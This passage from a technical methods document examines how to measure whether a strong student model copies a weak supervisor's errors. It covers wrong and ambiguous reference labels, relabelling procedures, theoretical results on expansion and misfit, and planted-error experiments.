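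- **Second level:** The supervisor got every item wrong. If it had been right, the item would have been in the lowest level.
- **Higher levels:** The supervisor could have been right or wrong, but at least one larger model got every item wrong.

The first two levels therefore have no items to compare. The comparison uses only items that a larger model got wrong, and these may be unusual, especially if the supervisor got them right.

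Replacing the supervisor with another run of the same model does not fully solve this. The new run will repeat the supervisor's stable errors and mark those items as difficult. Matching on difficulty would then remove some of the errors that the student is most likely to have learned, leaving a larger share of accidental ones. The remaining gap could be too small, even though the supervisor was not used in the scoring.

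Including the ceiling model causes a different problem. If it is the largest of the four models, the scale contains only items it gets right, and any item it gets wrong goes into an extra group above the top level. Its accuracy is then fixed at 100% at every level of the scale and 0% in the extra group, so comparing it with the student within a level or group no longer works as a separate control.

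It is safer to define difficulty using several models from families other than the supervisor's and the student's. This keeps the supervisor's own results out of the difficulty scale, though it may also remove some copied errors, because different families can share misconceptions.

Some tasks have difficulty ratings that do not come from the models. The chess puzzles, for example, have Elo ratings, which the website Lichess calculates from how well people of different strengths solve them. Burns and colleagues warn that a puzzle that is easy for people may be hard for a model. The rating also covers the whole solution, while the models in their experiment only had to find the first move.

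For tasks without such ratings, they asked GPT-4 which of two questions was easier and turned many of these comparisons into a score. The scores agreed fairly well with human ratings and weak models' confidence on reasoning tasks such as maths, but less well on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate longer questions as harder, even though the extra context could make them easier for small models. Matching on these scores could therefore pair items that GPT-4 rates as equally hard when one is harder than the other for the supervisor and student.

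## Wrong and ambiguous reference labels in the subset

When the weak label differs from the reference label, the supervisor has usually made a mistake, but sometimes the reference label is wrong and the supervisor is right. If the student also answers such an item correctly, the scoring counts that answer as a repeat of the supervisor's error. Wrong reference labels can be common in this subset even if they are rare in the whole test set, because a good supervisor makes few real errors.

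### The arithmetic of wrong references

Suppose a two-class test has 10,000 items, 3% of the reference labels are wrong, and the supervisor gives the true answer 90% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the items divide like this:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor gives the true answer | 8,730 | 270 |
| Supervisor gives the wrong answer | 970 | 30 |

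The weak label and the reference differ on 970 + 270 = 1,240 items. The supervisor was right on 270 of these, or about 22%. On the 30 items in the last cell, the weak label matches a wrong reference label, so the scoring wrongly counts the supervisor as right.

If e is the share of wrong references and v is the supervisor's true accuracy, the share of the subset with wrong references is

q = e·v / [e·v + (1 − e)(1 − v)]

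| Supervisor's true accuracy | 1% of references wrong | 3% wrong | 6% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 7% | 13% |
| 80% | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| 90% | 8% | 22% | 36% |
| 95% | 16% | 37% | 55% |
| 97% | 25% | 50% | 67% |

When the supervisor and the reference labels are equally accurate, as in the middle column, where both are 97% accurate, half of the apparent supervisor errors are errors in the reference labels.

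An evaluator knows only the supervisor's measured accuracy, w, and has to estimate e from an audit. Under the same assumptions, the true accuracy is v = (w − e)/(1 − 2e). In the example, w is 87.6%, so v is 90%.

Keeping only the items that several supervisors all got wrong makes the problem worse. It removes errors that only one supervisor made, but a wrong reference is wrong for every supervisor. Two supervisors with 90% true accuracy and independent errors would share 97 real errors, and the subset would also include 243 items where both were right and the reference was wrong. Real supervisors share many more errors than that, so wrong references would make up a smaller proportion of the subset.

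### The effect on the student's score

Suppose a student corrects half of the 970 real errors and gives the true answer on 95% of the 270 items with wrong references. It gets credit for 485 real corrections and for about 14 items where it happened to match a wrong reference. Its measured a_W is 499/1,240, or about 40%, although it corrected 50% of the supervisor's real errors.

If t is the share of real errors the student corrects and r is its true accuracy on the items with wrong references, then

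measured a_W = (1 − q)·t + q·(1 − r)

A student that knew every true answer would score only 78% in this example.

The scoring would report roughly 741 shared errors, but both models gave the true answer on about 256 of them. On a multiple-choice test, the student would appear to have repeated the supervisor's exact wrong answer on those items, which usually looks like good evidence of copying.

Accuracy on the supervisor-right subset barely changes, because only 30 of its 8,760 items have wrong references. The gap between a_R and a_W therefore widens. If a_R is 95%, the gap grows from 45 points to 55, and error consistency rises with it.

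Wrong references can also create a false trend in which students seem to imitate better supervisors more. If students correct half of their supervisor's real errors, however accurate the supervisor is, their measured a_W will be about 47% for a supervisor with 70% true accuracy, 40% for one with 90% and 28% for one with 97%.

Wrong references can even reverse the ranking of two students. With the 97% supervisor, suppose student A corrects 50% of the real errors and is right on 80% of the items with wrong references, while student B corrects 55% and is right on 99%. Student B is better on both kinds of item but scores 28%, while student A scores 35%.

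Subtracting the ceiling model's error rate removes part of this bias, because a ceiling model that gives the true answers is marked wrong on the same items. But the ceiling model may have learned the annotators' systematic mistakes from the reference labels. If so, it is marked correct when it repeats them, and the student's excess error looks larger than it is.

### When the wrong references are on hard items

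Annotators probably make more mistakes on hard items. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 items are easy and 2,000 are hard, and the supervisor is truly right on 97.5% of the easy items and 60% of the hard ones. The table compares 300 wrong reference labels spread evenly over the test set with 300 that fall mostly on hard items.

| | Spread evenly | Mostly on hard items |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong references on easy items | 240 | 60 |
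| Wrong references on hard items | 60 | 240 |
| Apparent supervisor errors | 1,240 | 1,105 |
| Share due to wrong references | 22% | 18% |
| Share among easy items only | 55% | 23% |
| Share among hard items only | 4% | 17% |
| Real supervisor errors scored as right | 30 | 98 |

Moving the wrong references to hard items slightly lowers their share of the subset, because the supervisor more often makes the same mistake as the annotator. The student is also less likely to give the true answer on those items, so fewer of its correct answers are marked wrong.

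However, the scoring now misses more than three times as many real supervisor errors. These may include the errors an evaluator most wants to study. If the annotator and the supervisor both took a sarcastic review literally, the item goes into the supervisor-right subset, and the scoring counts a new error against a student that understood the sarcasm.

If a hard item has more than two possible answers and its reference label is wrong, a supervisor that also gets it wrong will often choose a different wrong answer, so the item stays in the subset. The share of wrong reference labels in the subset also doesn't fall if the items are hard only for people, such as questions that need specialist knowledge the supervisor has.

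If wrong references are spread evenly, more than half of the supervisor's apparent errors on easy items may not be errors. This matters because the supervisor's confident errors would otherwise be the most informative about imitation. An evaluator who reports a_W by confidence band should relabel the items in the confident band first.

### What audits have found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked the labels in ten widely used image, text and audio datasets. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged item, or a random sample of flagged items in the largest datasets. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten datasets, with rates of 2.9% for IMDB film reviews, 3.9% for Amazon reviews and about 6% for ImageNet.

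Audits of language-model benchmarks have found similar or higher rates. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a general-knowledge test, contain errors. It also notes that wrong answer keys limit the achievable score on ArabicMMLU to about 96%. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that developers rarely revise labels after release, and that later benchmarks copy those labels, including the wrong ones.

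These averages cover whole test sets. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) provide direct evidence that faulty references are more common among the questions models get wrong. They tested fourteen models on 3,076 medical questions, used the answers of twelve to choose 612 questions, and had a language model audit the answer keys. The auditor saw the questions in shuffled order, without any model's answer, and chose its own answer before judging the key. A second reviewer tried to defend every key the auditor had rejected, and a key counted as faulty only if this reviewer rejected it too.

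| Questions | Audited | Faulty or ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models right | 60 | 0 |
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models wrong | 107 | 65 (61%) |

At least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer on 94 of the questions that all twelve missed. The audit found a fault in 59 of these questions, and in 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models'. A statistic based on matching wrong answers would have counted many of these as shared mistakes.

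Removing the 125 faulty questions raised every model's accuracy by only two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. Faulty references can therefore have little effect on a leaderboard even when they account for most of the questions that all the models get wrong. The auditor and reviewer may make some of the same mistakes as the models they were checking. Nananukul and Kejriwal have released the flagged questions for doctors to review.

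A much smaller manual check is consistent with this. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), one of the researchers checked the reference answers for 25 trivia questions that a model had answered correctly and 25 it had answered incorrectly. Three reference answers were wrong, all for questions the model had answered incorrectly.

#### Coding tests that reject correct solutions

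SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems in which automated tests take the place of reference labels. A model passes a problem if its code passes every test. Three experts reviewed each problem before release to remove unfair ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 problems:

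- In 49, the tests required implementation details that the problem did not mention, such as a particular function name.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem did not ask for.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model often failed. The 82 problems behind that figure are 16.4% of the full benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of its problems. A weak-to-strong test selects items where the supervisor disagrees with the reference, rather than items a strong model failed, but this selection also favours faulty references.

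### Items without one right answer

On some items, competent annotators disagree even after careful thought, so "supervisor wrong" means only a disagreement with whoever chose the recorded answer.

Most of the reviews counted in the IMDB figure above are ambiguous. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers supported it. Of the 725 reviews that met this definition, only 173 had a majority for the opposite label. The workers reached no majority on the other 552. Clear mistakes therefore made up about 0.7% of the 25,000 reviews, and reviews with no majority made up another 2.2%.

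The text datasets that Burns and colleagues used probably include many items whose correct label is unsettled. Four of the 22 datasets are about ethics, one is about the sentiment of Twitter posts, and another is about whether sentences are acceptable English.

Expert relabelling doesn't necessarily settle which labels are correct. For *Same Output, Different Gold* (2026), an expert relabelled 2,628 prompts in six languages by marking passages in each one. The new labels differed from the originals on 22% of prompts, about as much as two annotators usually differ. The paper treats both sets as equally defensible references.

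#### Preference data

Disagreement is greatest when people choose between two chatbot replies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that had several annotations for each pair:

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Pairs with diverging preferences | 39% | 24% |
| Weighted kappa between annotators | 0.27 | 0.39 |

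A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different replies, unless all the preferences were slight or ties. Taste or an unclear request influenced more than three-quarters of the disagreements. For example, annotators often differed over how long or detailed a reply should be.

A published dataset may not show how much annotators disagreed. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the pairs with the most disagreement, and many datasets contain only one choice per pair. If annotators would split 60–40 on a pair and the dataset records one of their choices at random, a supervisor that predicts the majority choice will be counted as wrong 40% of the time.

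Song, Watson and colleagues (*First-Order In-Context Shapley*, 2026) audited the test set of Anthropic's public preference data, which the released weak-to-strong code uses. A language model judged the recorded preference faulty in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs. If that rate were correct and the faults were independent of the supervisor's errors, a supervisor with 75% true accuracy would score about 66% against the recorded preferences, and about 40% of its apparent errors would be due to faulty reference labels. The rate is uncertain because it depends on one model's judgement.

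#### How ambiguous items affect the score

Ambiguous items, unlike wrong references, pull a_W towards 50% if the student matches their recorded answers about half the time. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 test items are ambiguous and the supervisor matches the recorded answer on half of them. The subset then contains the other 150 and 970 real errors. A student that matches the recorded answer on about half of those 150 would score 33% if it corrected 30% of the real errors, and 76% if it corrected 80%.

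The student and supervisor may also share a preference, such as for longer replies. If the student agreed with the supervisor on 80% of the ambiguous items and corrected half of the real errors, it would score 46%. The lower score would reflect the shared preference, which the student may or may not have learned from the weak labels.

The main result should therefore exclude items on which annotators did not reach a clear majority, under a rule fixed in advance. For those items, the evaluator can separately report how often the student agrees with the supervisor's label and compare that rate with the ceiling model's.

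### Relabelling the test items

If the budget allows, annotators should relabel the whole supervisor-wrong subset and a random sample of the supervisor-right one. Otherwise a random sample from each will do:

1. Draw the items at random from each subset and shuffle them together.
2. Show annotators the item and the possible answers. Hide the reference label, every model's answer and the subset the item came from.
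3. Have at least three people answer each item independently. Include the options "more than one answer is defensible" and "none of these answers is right".
4. Apply a rule chosen in advance to sort the references into confirmed, wrong and ambiguous.
5. Recalculate the supervisor's, student's and ceiling model's scores, and publish the results before and after.

Annotators need enough time to check each item. When Northcutt and colleagues asked experts to recheck some ImageNet labels, the experts spent 67 seconds on each image, while crowd workers spent 5. The experts still disagreed at first on 23% of the images. Crowd workers also accepted the algorithm's suggested label on some images where the experts thought neither label fitted, which is a good reason not to show annotators a suggested label. At 67 seconds per item, three people would need about 69 hours in total to relabel 1,240 items.

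Language models are cheaper, but the result can depend heavily on which model checks the labels. Song and colleagues found 191 faulty pairs in the preference test set when they used one model, but only 118 when they required at least two of three models to agree, and 38 when they required all three. They warn that agreement between these judges and the models under test may partly reflect shared habits.

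Suppose annotators relabel 300 items from each subset of the 10,000-item test. Among the items the supervisor labelled wrongly, they confirm 210 reference labels, reject 60 and find 30 ambiguous.

| Supervisor-wrong sample | Items | Student accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original references | 300 | 40% |
| Wrong references corrected | 240 | 49% |
| Ambiguous items also left out | 210 | 50% |

The 60 items with wrong reference labels are removed from the subset because the supervisor labelled them correctly. The last figure has a margin of error of about 7 points because it is based on only 210 items.

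Corrections can also move items into the subset. If the supervisor-right sample contains one item on which the reference and the supervisor were both wrong, that item stands for about 29 others like it, while each item in the supervisor-wrong sample stands for about 4. With these weights, a_W is 48% if the student got that one item wrong and 52% if it got it right. Even if the supervisor-right sample contained no wrong references, the full set it was drawn from could still have about 110. It is often worth checking a larger sample of supervisor-right items.

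### Rechecking only the disagreements

Rechecking only the items on which the supervisor and the reference disagree saves money and finds most of the wrong references, but every correction then raises the supervisor's measured accuracy. In the example with wrong references mostly on hard items, that accuracy would rise from 89% to 91%, above the true 90%. The 98 errors the supervisor shared with the references would not be rechecked, so they would never enter the subset.

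Using the strong student's answers to choose which items to recheck is worse, because it removes items where the student was wrongly marked incorrect but keeps those where it was wrongly marked correct. Suppose a student corrects half of the 970 real errors and is truly right on 60% of the 270 items with wrong references. It matches the wrong reference on the other 108. Before any rechecking, its a_W is 48%. If annotators recheck only the items where the student disagrees with the reference, they remove 162 items with wrong references and leave the 108 on which it was marked correct, so its a_W rises to 55%. Rechecking all the items would give 50%.

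The annotators' mistakes add to this bias. If they wrongly reject a correct reference on one of the student's real errors, the student's score goes up, and rechecking can't lower it. Different reference labels would also be corrected for different students, so their scores would no longer be based on the same labels.

Many audits use models' answers to select the items that people review. For *Jais 3*, judges reviewed every item that at least one strong model missed. In *Beyond Accuracy: A Multidimensional Evaluation of Statistical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers reviewed only the questions that at most one model answered correctly, and found two wrong keys in one exam. This method finds bad items efficiently, but it misses wrong keys that match the models' answers and does not give an unbiased error rate.

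Northcutt and colleagues measured how much such a search can miss. Their algorithm flagged about 11% of the ImageNet images, and the confirmed errors came to 6% of the dataset. Experts then examined a random sample of the unflagged images and found that 16% of those labels were also wrong, mostly because an image showed more than one object. This raised the estimated error rate for the dataset to about 20%.

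Northcutt and colleagues' ranking of models also shows how selection can favour a particular model. On the images with corrected labels, ResNet-18 moved from last of 34 models under the original labels to first under the new ones, while NASNet fell from first to 29th. They suggest that larger models had learned the systematic errors in the original labels. But predictions from a related network, ResNet-50, were used to select the images and propose the new labels, and ResNet-50 rose from 20th to second. Using ResNet-50 in this way may explain at least part of the reversal. A student would have the same advantage if its predictions were used to select items for review and propose the corrections.

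Rechecking the items where a student disagrees with the reference labels also cannot show whether it saw those labels during pretraining, because a student that remembers them will agree with them even where they are wrong. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems its auditors considered almost impossible, and the model's reasoning on one included details from the software's release notes. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* reports that one reward model agreed with 78% of the labels identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. After relabelling, an evaluator can check the student the same way. If it matches the wrong labels much more often than other models of similar ability, it may have remembered some of the answers that look like corrections.

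## Which supervisor errors students copy: theory and planted errors

A single a_W averages over different kinds of supervisor error, and a student may correct nearly all errors of one kind while repeating nearly all of another. Theoretical work suggests which kinds a student is most likely to copy. Experimenters have also tested this by planting errors (making some training labels wrong according to a rule they chose).

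### Errors with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues observe that a mislabelled item often resembles correctly labelled ones. Their example rule labels a film review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". It would mislabel "an incredible waste of a good cast" but get "a horrible waste of a good cast" right. A student that gives both reviews the same answer must contradict one of the labels. If the mislabelled review has five correctly labelled paraphrases and the student answers all six alike, copying the error contradicts five weak labels, while correcting it contradicts only one. Training on the weak labels then pushes the student towards the right answer, even though it never sees a reference label.

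Suppose the rule labels 100 negative reviews and gets 20 wrong. Sixteen of those 20 each have five correctly labelled paraphrases, and the other four have none.

| | Correctly labelled | Mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 16 groups of paraphrases | 80 | 16 |
| Reviews with no paraphrases | 0 | 4 |

A student that gives one answer to each group fits the weak labels best by answering "negative" for all 16 groups and copying the four isolated errors. It corrects 16 of the 20 errors, so a_W is 80%.

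#### The definition of expansion

Lang and colleagues call the items that resemble a given item its neighbours. These could be its paraphrases, or items close to it in a pretrained model's representation. Expansion measures how many mislabelled items have correctly labelled neighbours. Within one true class, let U be the correctly labelled items that a student gets right and treats the same as all their neighbours. The expansion is at least c if, for every student that training could produce,

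(share of mislabelled items with a neighbour in U) > c × (share of correctly labelled items in U)

The condition can ignore sets U below a chosen minimum size. In the example, if a student gets 12 of the 16 groups right, U contains 75% of the correctly labelled reviews. Their neighbours include 12 of the 20 mislabelled reviews, or 60%. The ratio of 60% to 75% is 0.8, and it is the same however many groups the student gets right.

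If the student always treats neighbours alike, every neighbour of an item in U gets the same answer as that item. Within one class that answer is correct, so a_W is higher than c times a_R. For example, with an expansion c of 0.8 and an a_R of 95%, the student must correct at least 76% of the supervisor's errors in that class.

The published theorem covers the student's error on all the labelled items in a class. If α is the supervisor's error rate there, then

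student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 3c/2)

plus a term that grows with the share of items the student does not treat like their neighbours. The theorem applies only if the student fits the weak labels reasonably well. The student in the example disagrees with 16% of the weak labels, which gives a bound of 16% + 20% × (1 − 1.2), or 12%. Its actual error rate is 4%, so the bound is loose, but it is still below the rule's error rate of 20%. Without expansion, the same reasoning would give only 16% + 20%, or 36%. A bound from earlier research on weak supervision would give 64% if the rule were equally inaccurate on positive reviews, because that bound takes no account of the kind of model that learns from the labels.

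Real students do not always give neighbouring items the same answer, so Lang and colleagues extend the theorem to students that answer most items the same way as most of those items' neighbours. The extension needs a stricter form of expansion that still holds after the least important links between neighbours are removed.

#### Students that can fit every weak label

The argument fails if the student can easily tell neighbours apart in the way the supervisor does. Lang and colleagues prove that the expansion condition fails whenever some version of the student could reproduce every weak label exactly. For instance, a classifier that only counts words can match the rule perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and no weight on any other word, so it corrects none of the rule's errors. A classifier built on a pretrained representation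 of meaning cannot separate the two words from their context so easily.

A more flexible student can therefore be worse, because it may fit the errors without getting similar items wrong. It may also fit the correct labels better, so the theory does not predict whether a larger model will copy more. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied less although they had more capacity to fit the labels. Expansion could explain this if larger models are better at recognising that two items have the same meaning, but nobody has measured expansion for those models.

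#### Expansion measured on film reviews

To estimate expansion on real film reviews, Lang and colleagues needed neighbours with the right properties. They took a review that the rule had mislabelled, paraphrased it without the word that caused the error, and asked GPT-4 to paraphrase a sentence so that it included the word for the correct class. They then trained classifiers on many samples of the data and used the lowest expansion they found as their estimate.

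The bound also gives a minimum a_W when we apply the earlier method, which calculates corrections from the rule's error rate, the student's error rate and how often the two disagree.

| True class | Expansion | Bound on student error | Student's error | Minimum a_W from the bound | Estimated a_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 5% | 4% | 82% | 86% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 37% | 35% | 38% | 41% |

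The student corrected most of the rule's errors in the class with higher expansion, as the theory predicts. The agreement is close, but one dataset is not enough evidence to rely on it. The search for the lowest expansion could have missed a lower value, in which case the true bound would be weaker. The calculation also uses the trained student's disagreement with the rule and needs reference labels to identify the mislabelled reviews, so it is more useful for explaining a result than for predicting one.

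An evaluator can use the same idea without calculating a bound. The evaluator paraphrases each supervisor-wrong item until the supervisor labels a version correctly, then compares the student's answers on the original and the paraphrase. If the student is wrong on "an incredible waste" and right on "a horrible waste", it has probably learned to react to "incredible" as the supervisor does. The ceiling model should also answer both versions, in case the paraphrase is easier.

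### When disagreement guarantees a gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result about how much a student improves on its supervisor. They call the student's error against the weak labels its misfit. Under their assumptions,

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

where each quantity is an average squared difference. The student's gain is at least as large as its misfit, so the more it fails to fit the weak labels, the more it improves.

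The result depends on three assumptions:

- The student chooses from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. This holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer of a pretrained model.
- One of those functions gives the true answers.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the weak labels over the whole population of items.

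The proof is mostly geometric. It represents the supervisor's predictions, the student's predictions and the true answers as three points, with the last two inside the convex set.

1. The student could move a small step in a straight line towards the truth without leaving the set.
2. It is already as close to the supervisor as any point in the set, so this step cannot bring it closer.
3. The angle at the student, between the directions to the truth and to the supervisor, must therefore be at least 90 degrees.
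4. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Those three squared distances are the supervisor's error, the misfit and the student's error.

#### Squared error and accuracy

A student can have lower squared error than its supervisor without correcting any of the supervisor's wrong answers. Suppose two paraphrases are both negative, so their true value is 0. The supervisor gives them probabilities of 20% and 90% of being positive, and the student must give both the same probability. The student fits the supervisor's probabilities best by predicting their average, 55%.

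| | First review | Second review | Average squared error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 20% | 90% | 0.425 | 50% |
| Student | 55% | 55% | 0.303 | 0% |

The squared error falls by exactly the misfit, about 0.123. But the student has corrected none of the supervisor's errors and has made a new one.

Accuracy on a two-class task has no equivalent guarantee, because a student that disagrees with its supervisor can either correct an error or introduce one. In the running example, student B disagrees with its supervisor almost twice as often as student A but is no more accurate, so an evaluator who used disagreement to measure improvement would wrongly rank B far ahead.

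Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for finite training data and for students that can only approximate the truth. It adds several error terms, one of which grows with the square root of the student's best possible error. If that error is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, which could easily exceed the misfit.

Charikar and colleagues tested the result on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, and the gain closely matched the misfit. Both tasks involve predicting a number, which suits the theorem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends the result to a loss that compares probability distributions, again under specific assumptions. For classification, it derives limits that depend on the supervisor's accuracy and calibration, and it warns against training the student for too long.

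### The part of an error that a student inherits

The misfit result does not identify which errors survive. Li and Cai answer this for students that are linear in their training labels. Such a student keeps the part of the supervisor's error that its own features can express and filters out the rest. In the simplest case, where training projects the labels onto those features,

student error = lowest possible error + inherited part of the supervisor's error

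The lowest possible error is the error the student would have after training on perfect labels. Suppose it is 0.02, and two supervisors each have a squared error of 0.20. The table shows what happens if the student can express different amounts of the supervisors' errors.

| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Error the student can express | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Error the student filters out | 0.15 | 0.05 |
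| Student's error after training | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The supervisors are equally accurate, but A is a much better teacher for this student. A student with different features could do better with B. Even a less accurate supervisor could be the better choice if the student filtered out most of its errors.

In a simulation by Li and Cai, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when the errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did. Li and Cai used only artificial data and leave open how often this happens in practice. The linear assumption also fails under full fine-tuning of a language model, because training changes the features.

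*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) compares the internal representations of the weak supervisor and the strong student. It identifies what the student could learn but the supervisor could not, then uses this to calculate how far weak supervision holds the student back. The theory also describes some errors that the student can correct even if it overfits the weak labels. The paper derives a measure from the representations that needs no labels, and this measure predicted performance trends in experiments with 52 language models on five text tasks. The measure relies on extra assumptions about the representations, so it is consistent with Li and Cai's proof that unlabelled data cannot generally reveal whether a student will improve. It predicts overall performance, not a_W.

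Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse simple models and find three ways for a student to outperform its teacher:

- The teacher fits its own training data too closely, and stronger regularisation (a penalty on complicated solutions) in the student compensates.
- The student's regularisation suits the task better than the teacher's does.
- The student learns easy features of the task from the teacher and gets harder ones from its own pretraining.

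These mechanisms probably correct different errors. A supervisor that overfits will make mistakes that change when it is retrained, and a student can smooth these out without knowing more about the task. A supervisor that lacks a feature, such as the ability to detect sarcasm, will make the same mistakes each time it is retrained, and the student needs better knowledge to correct them. Reporting a_W separately for stable and unstable supervisor errors would suggest which mechanism is correcting them.

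### Errors planted in simple classifiers

These theories predict that a student will copy errors that it can easily express and that have few correctly labelled neighbours. It is hard to vary either property on its own with a real supervisor, but planting errors makes this possible. Burns and colleagues ran several experiments with planted errors alongside their main ones.

The first experiments used simple linear classifiers to guarantee that the student could reproduce the supervisor. The classifiers' inputs were internal features saved from a mid-sized GPT-4-family model as it processed the SciQ science questions. Each supervisor used only the first few of these features, while the student used all of them. The student could therefore copy a supervisor exactly by ignoring the features that the supervisor lacked. The supervisors trained on 10,000 items and produced hard labels for another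 13,000.

The experimenters compared three kinds of weak label:

| Weak labels | Can the student reproduce the errors? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| From a supervisor with fewer features | Yes, exactly | Little improvement over the supervisor |
| Reference labels with random errors, at the same accuracy | No | Student much more accurate than the labels |
| From a supervisor with 300 features, plus random errors | Only the supervisor's own errors | Student close to the 300-feature supervisor |

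When the errors were fully reproducible, the student's agreement with the supervisor was well above the supervisor's accuracy. It did not reach 100%, probably because the training data was limited and light regularisation kept the student from fitting every label.

The mixed labels show how a student can appear to correct errors while keeping all the systematic ones. Suppose the 300-feature supervisor is 75% accurate and the experimenter flips 20% of its labels at random, which leaves them 65% accurate. A student that reproduced the original supervisor perfectly would score 75%, ten points above its training labels. If the supervisor's test labels were randomly flipped at the same rate, the student's a_W would be 43%, but it would have corrected none of the supervisor's own mistakes.

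The same could happen with human supervisors. If annotators sometimes press the wrong button and sometimes misunderstand the question, a student may copy their shared misunderstandings but not their slips. Its overall accuracy would then be higher than theirs.

### Six error patterns with the same accuracy

For full fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same number of errors. One set came from an ordinary weak model. They made the others by flipping enough of the reference labels to match the weak model's accuracy.

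| Error pattern | Items with wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak model | Those that the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | Those with the most characters |
| Shortest prompt | Those with the fewest characters |
| Ceiling unconfident | Those on which the ceiling model is least confident |
| Ceiling confidently correct | Those that the ceiling model gets right with most confidence |

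PGR varied widely between these patterns, although the labels were equally accurate. The student also began fitting the longest-prompt errors much earlier in training than a real weak model's errors. With random errors, performance often improved throughout training, because the student learned the correct signal without learning the errors.

Expansion is a plausible explanation. Under the random pattern with a 30% error rate, about 70% of a mislabelled item's neighbours have correct labels. Under the longest-prompt pattern, every item above a certain length is mislabelled, so a long item has hardly any correctly labelled neighbours of similar length. The student can fit all these errors by learning to treat long items differently.

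Copying length-based errors differs somewhat from copying a real supervisor's errors, because to give the wrong label to every long item, the student has to work out the right answer and then reverse it. A student that could answer 90% of long items correctly and copied the planted rule perfectly would have an a_W of 10%, while one that understood nothing about long items would guess and score about 50%. In this experiment, a lower a_W can therefore come from a more capable student.

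The two patterns based on the ceiling model separate copying from difficulty. When the wrong labels fall on items on which the ceiling model has low confidence, a low a_W is weak evidence of copying, because a strong model would often get those items wrong anyway. Difficulty is a poor explanation for the student's errors when the wrong labels fall on items that the ceiling model answers correctly with high confidence. The ceiling model will score 100% on test items selected this second way by construction, so a second ceiling model, trained with another random seed, gives a fairer comparison.

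### Putting the weak label in the prompt

The most extreme test by Burns and colleagues was the one that stated the weak model's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", in every prompt. Average PGR fell close to zero with both training methods:

| Training method | Average PGR on original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
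| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

For a supervisor with 70% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.2 is a gain of 4 percentage points, and a PGR of 0.002 is a gain of 0.04 points. With the confidence loss, the student's gain would fall from 16 points on the original task to less than one point. The confidence loss has a wide margin because it produced useful gains on several tasks but failed on most.

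A PGR near zero could also come from equal numbers of corrections and new errors. A more direct check, which the experimenters did not report, is to show the trained student each test item twice, once with "correct" in the planted sentence and once with "incorrect". A student that judges the item itself will give the same answer both times. If it changes its answer on 80% of items to follow the sentence, the sentence determines its answer on those items. This check needs no reference labels or ceiling model, because the item is the same in both versions.

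This method works only when the evaluator can change the cue without changing the correct answer. That is easy when the cue is a sentence added to the item, but most supervisor errors come from the item's own content.

### Designing a planted-error test

Planting errors avoids several problems with ordinary supervisor-wrong items. The evaluator decides how many errors there are, knows what they have in common and can spread them over easy and hard items.

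Suppose an evaluator reverses the training label of every film review that mentions a sequel, which affects 15% of reviews. The results on the original reference labels might be:

| Training labels | Accuracy on reviews that mention a sequel | Accuracy on other reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 92% | 91% |
| Random errors in 15% of labels | 90% | 90% |
| Sequel reviews reversed | 30% | 90% |

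Sequel reviews are no harder than others for the ceiling model, and wrong labels in general lower accuracy by only about 2 points. The student loses the other 60 points by learning the planted rule. With a natural supervisor, an evaluator would need several of the controls described earlier to support a claim like this, and some uncertainty would remain.

Faulty reference labels also do less harm when the errors are planted than when they are the supervisor's own. If 3% of the references are wrong and the planted rule is unrelated to which ones, about 3% of the planted errors will be correct labels. In the earlier example, where the supervisor was truly right 90% of the time, 22% of its apparent errors were correct labels.

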